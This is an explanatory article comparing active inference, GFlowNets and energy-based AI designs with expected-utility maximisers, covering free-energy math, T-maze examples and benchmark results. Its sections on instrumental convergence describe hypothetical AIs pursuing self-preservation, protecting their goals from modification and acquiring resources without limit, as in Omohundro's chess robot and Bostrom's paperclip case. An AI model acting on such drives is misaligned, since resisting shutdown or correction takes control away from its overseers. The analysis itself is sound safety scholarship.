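# AI agents that do not maximise utility: active inference, GFlowNets and energy-based architectures

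## The question and the concepts it needs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The standard theory of rational agents comes from economics. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and a rational agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest utility on average. Several lines of AI research describe their systems differently. In active inference, which grew out of theoretical neuroscience, an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build objects such as molecules piece by piece, and produce good ones more often than bad ones instead of producing only the best. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that plans by lowering an energy, a number that is small for configurations that fit together or that the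 designer prefers. Whether these designs differ in substance from utility maximisers matters for AI safety, because the utility maximiser was the standard case in the best-known argument that advanced AI would be dangerous.

In *AGIs may value intrinsic rewards more than extrinsic ones*, posted on 17 November 2022, catubc argued that people value many activities, such as play and reading, that bring no external reward, and that an AI that began to behave the same way might be approaching general intelligence. In the comments, catubc asked whether anyone could design an AI that neither maximises a utility nor minimises a cost, and wondered whether it would be more than a cluster of computers running to no purpose.

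Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference and AI alignment, answered yes. He named four designs: active inference, GFlowNets, LeCun's architecture and ReduNet, a neural network whose layers each take a step to increase a quantity called rate reduction. He wrote that all four minimise some form of energy, not utility or cost. He called this a "deep philosophical departure", not just a change of name, though he was unsure whether anyone had written a piece explaining it. He also warned that it does not prevent instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. He considered this tendency roughly the same as capability, and thought an energy minimiser could be as bad for people as a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.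 He pointed to mild optimisation, which limits how hard a system pursues its objective, as a way to build an agent without this tendency.

There are reasons to doubt the first half of this answer. catubc had already quoted a passage from LeCun's proposal in which the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise an "intrinsic cost" over the long run, so at least one of the four designs minimises a cost. ReduNet maximises something, as the name of its principle indicates. *Free Energy Principle*, a reference entry by Leventov and plex last updated in December 2022, draws the same line as the forum reply: active inference, GFlowNets and LeCun's design are energy-based, while reinforcement learning is reward-based. But it adds that active inference yields reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory under simplifying assumptions, which is odd if active inference is a deep departure. Elsewhere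 Leventov supports the claim more specifically, arguing that active inference agents represent no utilities. On his account, they hold stronger or weaker beliefs about the world and about what kind of agent they are, and they act to make those beliefs come true.

Nobody can settle this while "utility", "cost" and "energy" float free, so the definitions come first.

### Utility, reward and cost

A policy is the rule that takes an agent from what it has observed to what it does. It may name one action, or it may give several actions probabilities. A reward is a number that arrives at each step as the agent acts, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjusts a policy so that the total reward, or its long-run average, goes up. Utility belongs to outcomes. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, then the expected utility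 of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose that a delivery robot has 100 parcels and that its utility is the number it delivers by evening. One road gets 60 parcels through for certain. Another gets 100 through on a good day and 10 on a bad day, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The expected utilities are 60 and 55, so a maximiser takes the first road.

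A cost is a number to be made small. If the same robot is given a cost equal to the number of parcels still undelivered in the evening, the expected costs of the two roads are 40 and 45, and a minimiser takes the first road again. The cost here is 100 minus the utility. Flipping the sign turns the highest value into the lowest, and adding 100 shifts every option equally, so the same option is still best. An agent that minimises an expected cost is therefore an expected utility maximiser, and the two halves of catubc's question are equivalent. The equivalence holds only for systems that use the number to pick the option with the best average. A system can also use a number to decide how often it picks each option, which is how energy is used.

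### Energy, entropy and temperature

An energy function assigns a single number to each configuration of some variables. *Energy-based Self-attentive Learning of Abstractive Communities for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) explains this number as a measure of incompatibility: a photograph of a cat should have low energy when paired with the word "cat" and high energy when paired with "bus". Energies only rank configurations and measure how far apart they are, and they need not add up to a fixed total.

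The Boltzmann distribution, or Gibbs distribution, turns energies into probabilities. It gives configuration x the probability

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z,

where E(x) is the energy, T is the temperature and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all configurations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Understanding Machine Learning Paradigms through the Lens of Statistical Thermodynamics* (2024) writes the same formula with β, the inverse of the temperature, as the parameter that controls how sharp the distribution is. The sum in Z is the practical difficulty. With ten possible labels a computer can add up ten terms, but with every possible sentence or image as a configuration it cannot, which is one reason why many designs work with bare energies and never compute the probabilities.

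The Boltzmann formula can also express any probability distribution with no zeros, if the temperature is set to one and the energy of x is defined as −ln p(x). *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) states more generally that any probability density can take the form of an energy-based model. The label "energy-based" therefore excludes very little. It describes how a model is written, which is not enough to predict how a system will behave.

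Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution q it is

H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x).

It is zero when one outcome has probability one, and largest when all outcomes are equally likely; a fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

It is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping them usually changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

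Free energy combines average energy with entropy:

F(q) = (average energy under q) − T · H(q).

A distribution with low free energy favours low-energy outcomes but stays spread out, and the temperature sets how much the spread counts relative to the energy. For example, if outcomes A, B and C have energies 0, 1 and 2 and the temperature is 1, their Boltzmann weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These add up to 1.503, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares this distribution with three others.

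| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average energy | Entropy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.613 | −0.363 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 (Boltzmann) | 0.425 | 0.832 | −0.408 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.099 | −0.099 |

Always choosing A gives the lowest average energy, and a pure cost minimiser would do exactly that. It does not give the lowest free energy, because it has no entropy to subtract. The even spread has plenty of entropy and pays too much energy for it. The Boltzmann distribution beats all three of its rivals, and a short calculation shows that it beats every other distribution too. Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula gives E(x) = −T ln p(x) − T ln Z. Putting this into the definition of free energy leaves

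F(q) = T · KL(q‖p) − T ln Z.

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising the free energy is the same as minimising the KL divergence. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals the Boltzmann distribution p, so p is the unique minimum. The variational free energy in active inference has the same form, with the temperature set to one and the energy taken from a probabilistic model of how observations arise.

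The temperature determines how much sampling differs from ordinary minimisation. At temperature 10, the three outcomes have probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the energies hardly matter. At temperature 0.1, outcome A has a probability above 0.9999. As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and sampling becomes indistinguishable from always picking the lowest-energy outcome. A designer who wants a system to sample instead of maximise therefore has to specify the temperature.

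### What "minimises a cost" can mean

Almost every modern AI system minimises something, but that "something" can be a training loss, a run-time objective or a preference about how the world turns out. These are largely unrelated, and using the same phrase for all of them causes a good deal of confusion.

A training loss is a number computed from a system's outputs on training examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to reduce it. Once trained, an ordinary image classifier labels each picture by running a fixed series of calculations, without reducing this loss or any other quantity.

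A run-time objective is a quantity that the finished system lowers each time it runs. Energy-based models usually have one. Given a photograph, such a model searches the possible labels for the one with the lowest energy. In *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Llinares-López and colleagues, 2022), the network optimises an energy to reach its answer, and a separate loss scores that answer so that training can improve the energy function. The gradients are hard to compute because one optimisation sits inside another, so Blondel and colleagues designed a family of losses to avoid this difficulty.

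The loss and the energy are different numbers. Suppose an untrained model is shown a picture of a cat and gives the label "cat" an energy of 1 and the label "dog" an energy of 0.5. The model answers "dog" because that label has the lower energy. One classic training loss, the perceptron loss, is the energy of the correct answer minus the lowest energy of any answer, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Training lowers the energy of "cat" and raises that of "dog" until the loss reaches zero. The energy of the winning answer can then be any number, since the perceptron loss depends only on the difference. *Understanding Machine Learning Paradigms through the Lens of Statistical Thermodynamics* explains that the hinge loss also requires a margin between the correct answer and its competitors. The loss and the energy do coincide in some cases, which is probably part of why people confuse them. *Energy-based Self-attentive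 Learning of Abstractive Communities for Spoken Language Understanding* points out that in a simple regression with squared error, the loss is the average energy over the training examples.

A system has a preference about how the world turns out when it scores states of the world that its own actions can bring about, and acts to reach the states that score well. The delivery robot has such a preference. If its usual road is closed, it takes another, because its score depends on parcels delivered and not on the road. The image classifier and the energy-based labeller have no comparable preference. Each responds to the picture it is given and has no tendency to act in ways that would bring it easier pictures.

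These properties occur in different combinations. The energy-based labeller has a training loss and a run-time objective but no preference about the world. A planner that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost has a run-time objective that is also a preference about the world. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that maps observations directly to actions. Such a policy does no search and so has no run-time objective, but it can still steer towards the same outcome from many starting points. A high reward during training shows only that training favoured behaviour that scored well on the training tasks, and doesn't guarantee that the finished policy steers towards reward. Leventov has complained that the popular slogan "reward is not the optimization target" is ambiguous in the same way, because "optimisation" could mean what happens in training or what the trained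 system does.

Even when an agent's preferences are about the world, its behaviour depends on exactly what its utility measures. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the value in the register, its best plan is to increment the register without playing chess, but it gains nothing by doing so if its utility is the number of games it actually wins. Both are preferences about the world, since the register is a physical object too.

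### Instrumental convergence and the maximiser

The computer scientist Omohundro used the chess robot to make a broader argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the lecture, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include self-improvement, protecting the utility function from modification, self-protection and acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on.

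Suppose the robot expects to win 50 more games if it keeps running, and has a 90 percent chance of staying on. Its expected number of wins is 45. If it spends the time of one game on a precaution that raises that chance to 99 percent, it expects 0.99 × 49 wins, or about 48.5, so it takes the precaution. The calculation gives survival no value of its own. The same reasoning applies to resources, because more space, time, matter and free energy (in the physicist's sense, the energy that drives machines) help with almost any goal.

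Omohundro argued that the same pressures towards maximising utility act on every AI, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Markets and natural selection penalise only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI, by contrast, would look for and remove every possible weakness in itself, he argued, and would eventually become a rational economic agent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) derives the resource drives from the maximisation of expected utility.

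The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its present name and stated it more carefully. Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chance of the agent's goal being realised for a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. He listed self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. J. Dmitri Gallow, who later examined the thesis using decision theory, observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

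One of his footnotes gives the clearest illustration of why the maximiser became the standard case. An agent has the goal of making 32 paperclips, and it makes them. If it maximises expected utility, it has no reason to stop, because there is always some small chance that it miscounted or that a clip fails the specification. It can keep testing the clips and gathering resources for further tests. Each test adds less expected utility than the one before, but even a tiny gain is enough to keep the agent going as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A maximiser has no level at which things are good enough, so even a goal that sounds bounded can lead it to seek resources without limit.

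Omohundro's argument that any AI will become a maximiser is the weaker part of the case. Bostrom doubted that the threat of exploitation gives agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency, because an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and may save effort. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales reconstructed the argument from exploitation and concluded that it fails. If he is right, advanced AIs that start out as something other than expected utility maximisers could remain so despite pressure from their rivals.

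That would not refute Bostrom's version, because his thesis does not mention maximisation. His argument for self-preservation requires that an agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and that the agent can make the goal more likely to be achieved if it continues to exist. A system that has only a training loss does not meet the first condition, and neither does a model whose run-time objective concerns only the label on a picture. An agent with a preference about how the world turns out may well meet both, whether its designers describe that preference as a utility, a cost or an energy.

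## Active inference: acting to match a preferred distribution

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference as an account of perception and action in the brain, and engineers have since used it to build software agents and robots. The designer gives the agent a preference distribution, which is a probability distribution over the observations or states it should encounter. The agent then acts so that what it expects to observe resembles that distribution. For example, a heating controller would have a preference distribution concentrated around 20 degrees, and would turn on the boiler when it predicted anything colder. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes this as a reversal of the usual approach to action selection. An active inference agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions most probably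 got it there, whereas an ordinary planner works out what it must do to reach the goal.

An active inference agent revises its beliefs to lower its variational free energy, which concerns observations that have already arrived. When it chooses a plan, it tries to lower a different quantity, expected free energy, which concerns the observations the plan would bring.

### One cycle of the agent

A standard test problem is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the junction. A reward is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has it.

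The agent needs a generative model, its own account of how its observations arise. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the common discrete version, which consists of two tables. The first gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The second gives the probability of moving from any state to any other under each action. In the maze, the hidden state includes the location of the reward, which the agent cannot see from the junction. The agent may have to learn the maze's true probabilities from experience.

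When an observation o arrives, the agent revises its belief about the hidden state s. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, but it requires P(o), the probability of the observation summed over all possible states, and that sum is often too long to compute. So the agent takes a manageable family of distributions Q(s) and looks for the member with the lowest variational free energy:

F(Q) = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)].

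E_Q means the average over states drawn from Q, and P(o, s) is the probability that the generative model gives to the state and the observation together. This has the usual form of a free energy, with −ln P(o, s) as the energy. Splitting P(o, s) in two different ways shows what it measures:

F(Q) = KL(Q(s)‖P(s)) − E_Q[ln P(o | s)],

F(Q) = KL(Q(s)‖P(s | o)) − ln P(o).

In the upper formula, the KL divergence is called complexity, and it grows as the new belief moves away from the old belief P(s). The other term measures accuracy, and it makes F lower the more likely the observation is under the new belief. The lower formula shows why minimising F works. F can never fall below −ln P(o), the surprisal of the observation, and equals it only when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior.

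Suppose the cue is correct 90 percent of the time and points left. An agent that ignores the cue and keeps its 50–50 belief has a free energy of 1.204. An agent that becomes certain of the left arm has a free energy of 0.799. An agent with the Bayesian belief, 90 percent left and 10 percent right, has a free energy of 0.693, which equals the surprisal of the cue, −ln 0.5.

Next the agent scores its options. Papers on active inference call a sequence of future actions a policy, but "plan" avoids confusion with the usual sense of that word. The expected free energy of a plan π is the sum, over the future time steps it covers, of

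G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P\*(o)].

Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the state if it follows the plan. Q(s | o, π) is the belief it would hold after also seeing o. P\*(o) is the preference distribution, and the average is over the states and observations the agent predicts under the plan.

The agent turns the scores into probabilities. In Torresan and colleagues' version, each plan gets a probability proportional to exp(−G(π) − F(π)), where F(π) is low if the plan fits the observations so far. This is a Boltzmann distribution over plans. For each action, their agents add up the probabilities of all the plans that include it at that moment, then take the action with the highest total. Other agents carry out the first step of the plan with the lowest G. Neither kind samples when choosing an action, although an agent could draw a plan from the distribution at random.

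The action changes the world, a new observation arrives, and the cycle repeats. Learning can happen less often than this cycle. For example, *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that gathers data over several episodes, refits its world model by minimising variational free energy, and then optimises its behaviour against expected free energy.

### Two readings of expected free energy

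Grouping the two terms about states in the formula for G gives

G(π) = −E[KL(Q(s | o, π)‖Q(s | π))] − E[ln P\*(o)].

The KL divergence measures how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs, so its average is the information the agent expects to gain. The remaining term measures how well the predicted observations satisfy the agent's preferences. Both terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores well if it is informative, leads to preferred observations, or both. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) calls the average of ln P\*(o) "utility", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these agents have no utility.

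Bayes' rule leads to the other common reading. It implies that Q(s | o, π)/Q(s | π) = P(o | s)/Q(o | π), where Q(o | π) is the predicted distribution of observations. Substituting this into the formula gives

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π)‖P\*(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))].

The KL divergence, now called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The other term, ambiguity, is the entropy of the observations given the state, averaged over the predicted states. A robot looking for its keys can reduce ambiguity by switching on the light, because in the dark the same arrangement of the room could produce many different observations.

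The risk term makes the agent try to match a distribution. Suppose that P\* gives one observation a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. A plan that always produces the favoured observation has a risk of −ln 0.8, or 0.223, while a plan that produces the two in the ratio 80 to 20 has zero risk. If the variation comes only from a noisy sensor, however, the second plan has an ambiguity of 0.500, so the agent chooses the first. The agent therefore accepts variation in what happens to it but avoids noise in its observations. For the same reason, it is not drawn to a screen of random static. The static is unpredictable but reveals nothing about any hidden state, so the information gain is zero.

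For agents that are still learning their models, Torresan and colleagues subtract two "novelty" terms from G. These terms measure how much the agent would learn about its own probability tables by following a plan, which gives it a further incentive to choose informative plans.

Advocates think the main advantage of active inference is that it combines goals and curiosity in one formula. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning often adds exploration as a separate component, whereas active inference has a single objective for both seeking information and pursuing goals. How much this matters depends on whether that objective follows from a more basic principle or was itself assembled from useful parts.

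### Does it all follow from one definition?

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues looked for a single definition that would yield all four formulas they found in use. Two are the readings derived above. The third replaces risk over observations with risk over states, which compares the states the agent predicts with the states it prefers. The fourth combines an expected energy with the entropy of the predicted states.

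Expected free energy can be defined as risk over observations plus ambiguity. The information-gain formula then equals it and the two formulas about states are upper bounds on it, which accounts for all four formulas, but nobody has rigorously justified this definition. The alternative definition, risk over states plus ambiguity, can be justified by starting from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states, but only the entropy formula follows from it. The two formulas about observations become lower bounds, and a plan that minimises a lower bound need not minimise expected free energy. Champion and colleagues count upper bounds as successes, which is generous, because the plan with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest expected free energy either. They leave open whether the choice of formula changes behaviour.

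They also found that an agent cannot always combine preferences over observations with preferences over states. For example, a designer might want an agent to observe "green" 80 percent of the time in a world with two states and a sensor that reports the right one 60 percent of the time. An agent that is always in the green state still sees green only 60 percent of the time, and solving for the state preferences that would produce 80 percent gives impossible probabilities of 2 and −1. The problem disappears if each state produces its own unique observation, and when the observations are the states themselves, all four formulas agree. They differ when the agent has to infer something hidden, which is when an information-seeking agent is most useful. Designers can still build a working agent with one formula, but they cannot assume that results for that formula apply to another.

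Millidge and colleagues questioned the origin of the quantity. The usual argument runs that agents must minimise variational free energy, that acting means minimising it into the future, and that the future is uncertain, so agents must minimise its expected value. Millidge and colleagues carried out this extension and got a different formula, which they called the free energy of the future. The two differ by one term:

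G(π) = free energy of the future − expected information gain.

The reason is that variational free energy includes a complexity term, which penalises large changes of belief. If an agent applies the same penalty to the changes it predicts, it avoids plans it expects to learn from. Expected free energy reverses the sign of this term, so the agent favours those plans. Curiosity therefore does not follow from simply minimising free energy into the future. Millidge and colleagues proposed instead minimising the divergence between the predicted and desired joint distributions over future states and observations, which keeps the incentive to explore and has a clearer starting point.

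Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that a true free energy of the future should bound the surprisal of future observations, as variational free energy does for present ones, and that expected free energy does not. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) had stated the opposite for future states, in a theory of physical systems that settle into a steady state. Champion and colleagues think the field now recognises the two free energies as very different, and they point out that Friston and coauthors later linked them only under special conditions, such as nearly noiseless sensing. The derivation by Millidge and colleagues is short and easy to check, and it seems right. The information term is best regarded as a design choice that has to be justified by better agent performance.

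### The T-maze

The maze shows what the information term contributes. Suppose the cue is now perfectly reliable, the correct arm gives a reward of +1 and the wrong arm −1, and the agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm after entering it. Choosing an arm at random gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Reading the cue and then entering the arm it indicates gives a reward of 1. Reading the cue also reveals which of two equally likely arms is correct, so it provides ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

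The agent needs preferences to compute expected free energy. Let P\* be proportional to exp(reward), which gives the reward a probability of 0.665, a neutral outcome 0.245 and the punishment 0.090. Assume also that the agent is indifferent between the two cue readings. The possible opening moves then have the following scores, where lower is better.

| Opening move | Preference cost, −E[ln P\*(o)] | Information gain | Expected free energy |
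|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the junction | 1.408 | 0 | 1.408 |
| Read the cue | 1.408 | 0.693 | 0.715 |
| Enter an arm at random | 1.408 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

Information gain makes reading the cue better than standing still, but not better than gambling, because an agent that enters an arm also learns where the reward was, though too late to use the knowledge. Reading the cue is better because of the next step, when the agent can count on the reward. That step has an expected free energy of 0.408, which brings the total to 1.123. After gambling, the agent is stuck with whatever it found, so the next step averages 1.408 and the total is 2.123.

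An expected utility maximiser will read the cue in this maze without any bonus for information, because it compares a plan worth 1 with a gamble worth 0. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) showed this in response to advocates of active inference, who had used the maze to argue that their agents do better than expected utility maximisers, which they said had no interest in the cue. Their argument probably depends on allowing only fixed sequences of actions, such as "cue, then left". Under that restriction, visiting the cue cannot change what the agent does next, and every sequence that ends in an arm is worth 0. But expected utility theory has always allowed plans such as "go where the cue points", which make the information valuable because it improves a later choice.

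Kuhn also examined a version in which the agent can leave an arm and correct its mistake. Gambling then yields 2 or 0, for an average of 1, and reading the cue always yields 1. An agent that cares only about average reward is indifferent, but Kuhn pointed out that any risk-averse agent prefers the cue. If utility is the square root of total reward, for example, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.707 and the cue has a utility of 1. Under the preferences used in the table, the two plans also tie in expected free energy, at 1.123, because both reveal the location of the reward after one move. To break the tie, a designer would have to make the punishment even less probable under P\*, much as an economist would make the utility function more concave.

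### How designers specify preferences

Someone has to specify the preferred distribution, P\*. Torresan and colleagues observe that active inference agents cannot, in general, learn what they ought to do, and that researchers who test them in reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the reward signal as the agent's preferred observation. In those tests, the designer's reward function still determines the goal. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* objects to standard reinforcement learning because the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is correct. The same objection applies to an active inference agent with a fixed preference distribution.

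A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state. In a grid of nine squares, P\* might give the goal 0.992 and every other square 0.001. Each of those other squares then carries a penalty of 6.9 nats, whether it is next to the goal or in the far corner, so the agent can't tell from the penalty whether it is getting closer. The sharpness of P\* also affects how readily the agent explores. Answering a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.693 nats, a tenth of the penalty for one step spent away from the goal. A soft preference spreads the probability, for example according to distance from the goal, so that the penalty falls as the agent gets closer and there is more room for exploration. A shaped preference changes over time and specifies an intermediate goal for every step.

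Torresan and colleagues compared all four combinations on a three-by-three grid. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn what their moves did. They started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, and only 6 of the 256 possible four-move plans succeeded. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes. With hard, shaped preferences, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, learning was slower, and the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. In most later episodes, at least 60 percent of these agents succeeded. Without shaping, agents with soft preferences were at the goal 15 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for those with hard preferences.

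The shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about how the grid worked, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path. These problems are tiny, but they show how much of an agent's competence can come from the person who writes its preferences.

### The dark room

The dark-room problem threatens any theory that explains behaviour as minimising surprise. If an agent acts to avoid surprise, it should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would ever surprise it. Animals do not do this, and a robot that did would be useless.

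The usual reply is that surprise depends on the distribution used to measure it. If an animal's preferred observations include food, warmth and company, a long stay in the dark is very improbable under those preferences, however easily the animal can predict the next hour of darkness. The junction in the maze is like the dark room. An agent that stays there knows exactly what it will see, yet staying has the worst score in the table. This is partly because the agent would learn nothing there, which leads to the second part of the reply, that places where the agent can learn something score better on expected free energy.

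The objection was tempting partly because some older papers, as Champion and colleagues point out, used the same notation for the probability of an observation under the agent's model and its probability under the agent's preferences. Champion and colleagues treat the first as a forecast and the second as a target. An agent stuck in the wrong arm can be certain of its forecast and still be far from its target. The distinction also fits poorly with Leventov's description of active inference agents as acting to make their beliefs come true, because a preference distribution is not, in the ordinary sense, a belief about what will happen.

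The reply works, but it makes the theory less ambitious. The agent avoids the dark room because of its preferences, which come from evolution or a designer. An agent that preferred darkness and silence would enter the room and stay once it had nothing more to learn elsewhere. A defender also cannot say that curiosity follows automatically from minimising free energy, given what Millidge and colleagues found. To predict what an active inference agent will do, one has to know P\*.

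### Performance against reinforcement learning

For years, researchers tested active inference mostly on small problems. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (*Distributional Active Inference*, 2026) judged that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods, and that attempts to adapt it had largely rediscovered familiar exploration techniques. Several recent systems do better, though the comparisons need careful interpretation.

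AXIOM, a model from the company VERSES, learns simple video games from pixels using built-in assumptions about objects (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025, *AXIOM*). It divides the picture into objects, sorts them into types, and learns simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, and which interactions switch an object from one motion to another. It adds components when it encounters something new and merges redundant ones. It uses no neural networks or gradient-based training. To choose an action, it simulates many plans and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy, in which the preference term is the log probability of reward.

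Heins and colleagues built ten games and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared their agent with BBF, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which has one. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
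| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM led in six games, tied with the better rival in two, and came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as better or on par in every game. It led by very large margins in Gold and Hunt. It also had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. However, its developers designed both the games and the assumptions about objects that suit them. They also confirmed that, given more than 10,000 steps, the rivals improve on the games they had failed to learn. The result is good evidence that AXIOM learns fast in worlds made of simple objects.

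AXIOM's performance is much weaker evidence for expected free energy. Removing the information-gain term raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are larger. Heins and colleagues explain that the term draws the agent towards informative states that also carry penalties. The term helped in Bounce. AXIOM's advantage seems to come from its world model rather than from the way it values information.

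*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), also from VERSES, compares active inference with other methods on a robotics benchmark that VERSES did not create. The task is to control a simulated household robot with a wheeled base and an arm. A high-level active inference model chooses skills such as moving, picking and placing, and a lower-level one computes the motions of the whole body. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another angle of approach. The best baseline was a 2022 system that chains separately trained reinforcement learning skills.

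| Task | Active inference | Reinforcement learning skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a house (move five objects) | 72.5% | 71% |
| Put groceries in and out of a fridge | 77% | 64% |
| Set a table from a closed drawer and fridge | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The baseline needed 100 million training steps for each of seven skills, whereas Pezzato and colleagues tuned each skill by hand over a few episodes. They also gave their system a floor map and the state of the drawers and fridges, and used a conventional path-finding algorithm for navigation. The test therefore compares a carefully engineered controller with a learned one, and the engineering may account for much of the gap. Both systems also use simplified grasping, in which an object within 15 centimetres of the gripper snaps into it.

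Akgül and colleagues did the opposite and put ideas from active inference inside a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average, using a compressed representation of the situation. They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks in three groups: soft robots, jointed robots, and jointed robots seen only through a camera. They ranked the methods by final performance, with 1 as the best possible rank, and theirs averaged 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0, the best in every group. An otherwise identical algorithm without the active inference component averaged 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8. The component increased computing time by about 12 percent. But this agent has an ordinary reward function and, as its designers acknowledge, no explicit expected free energy objective. The results show that active inference can improve a reward maximiser, but not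 whether an agent that minimises expected free energy would do as well.

Agents that stay closer to the original theory are still hard to scale. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Pong-like game with continuous motion, because earlier active inference agents had played such games on grids as small as five by six. The agent prefers to observe a collision between bat and ball. At each step it simulates several hundred random plans, up to 100 steps ahead, and starts on the one with the lowest expected free energy. As the sensors became noisier and the ball harder to predict, the agent continued to catch the ball more reliably than a controller that calculates the landing point directly, provided that it had enough plans and looked far enough ahead. The comparison included no reinforcement learning agent.

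They also left the information-gain term out of their main experiments because the agent already had an accurate model of the game. In a separate demonstration, they added an unknown friction to the bat and included the term, and the agent's estimate moved from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. Planning required a lot of computation throughout. One trial of 2.5 seconds of game time took about 4.5 million passes through the agent's model, and the experiments with agents that received only pixels as input ran on four graphics processors for three days.

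## GFlowNets: sampling in proportion to reward

An active inference agent is slow because it scores its plans again every time it acts. A GFlowNet does most of its computation during training. Once trained, it builds an object in a short series of steps, producing each possible object with a probability proportional to that object's reward. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and tested it on designing drug molecules. A program can estimate how well a molecule will bind to a protein, but the estimate may be wrong, so chemists want a varied set of promising candidates, not just the highest-scoring one.

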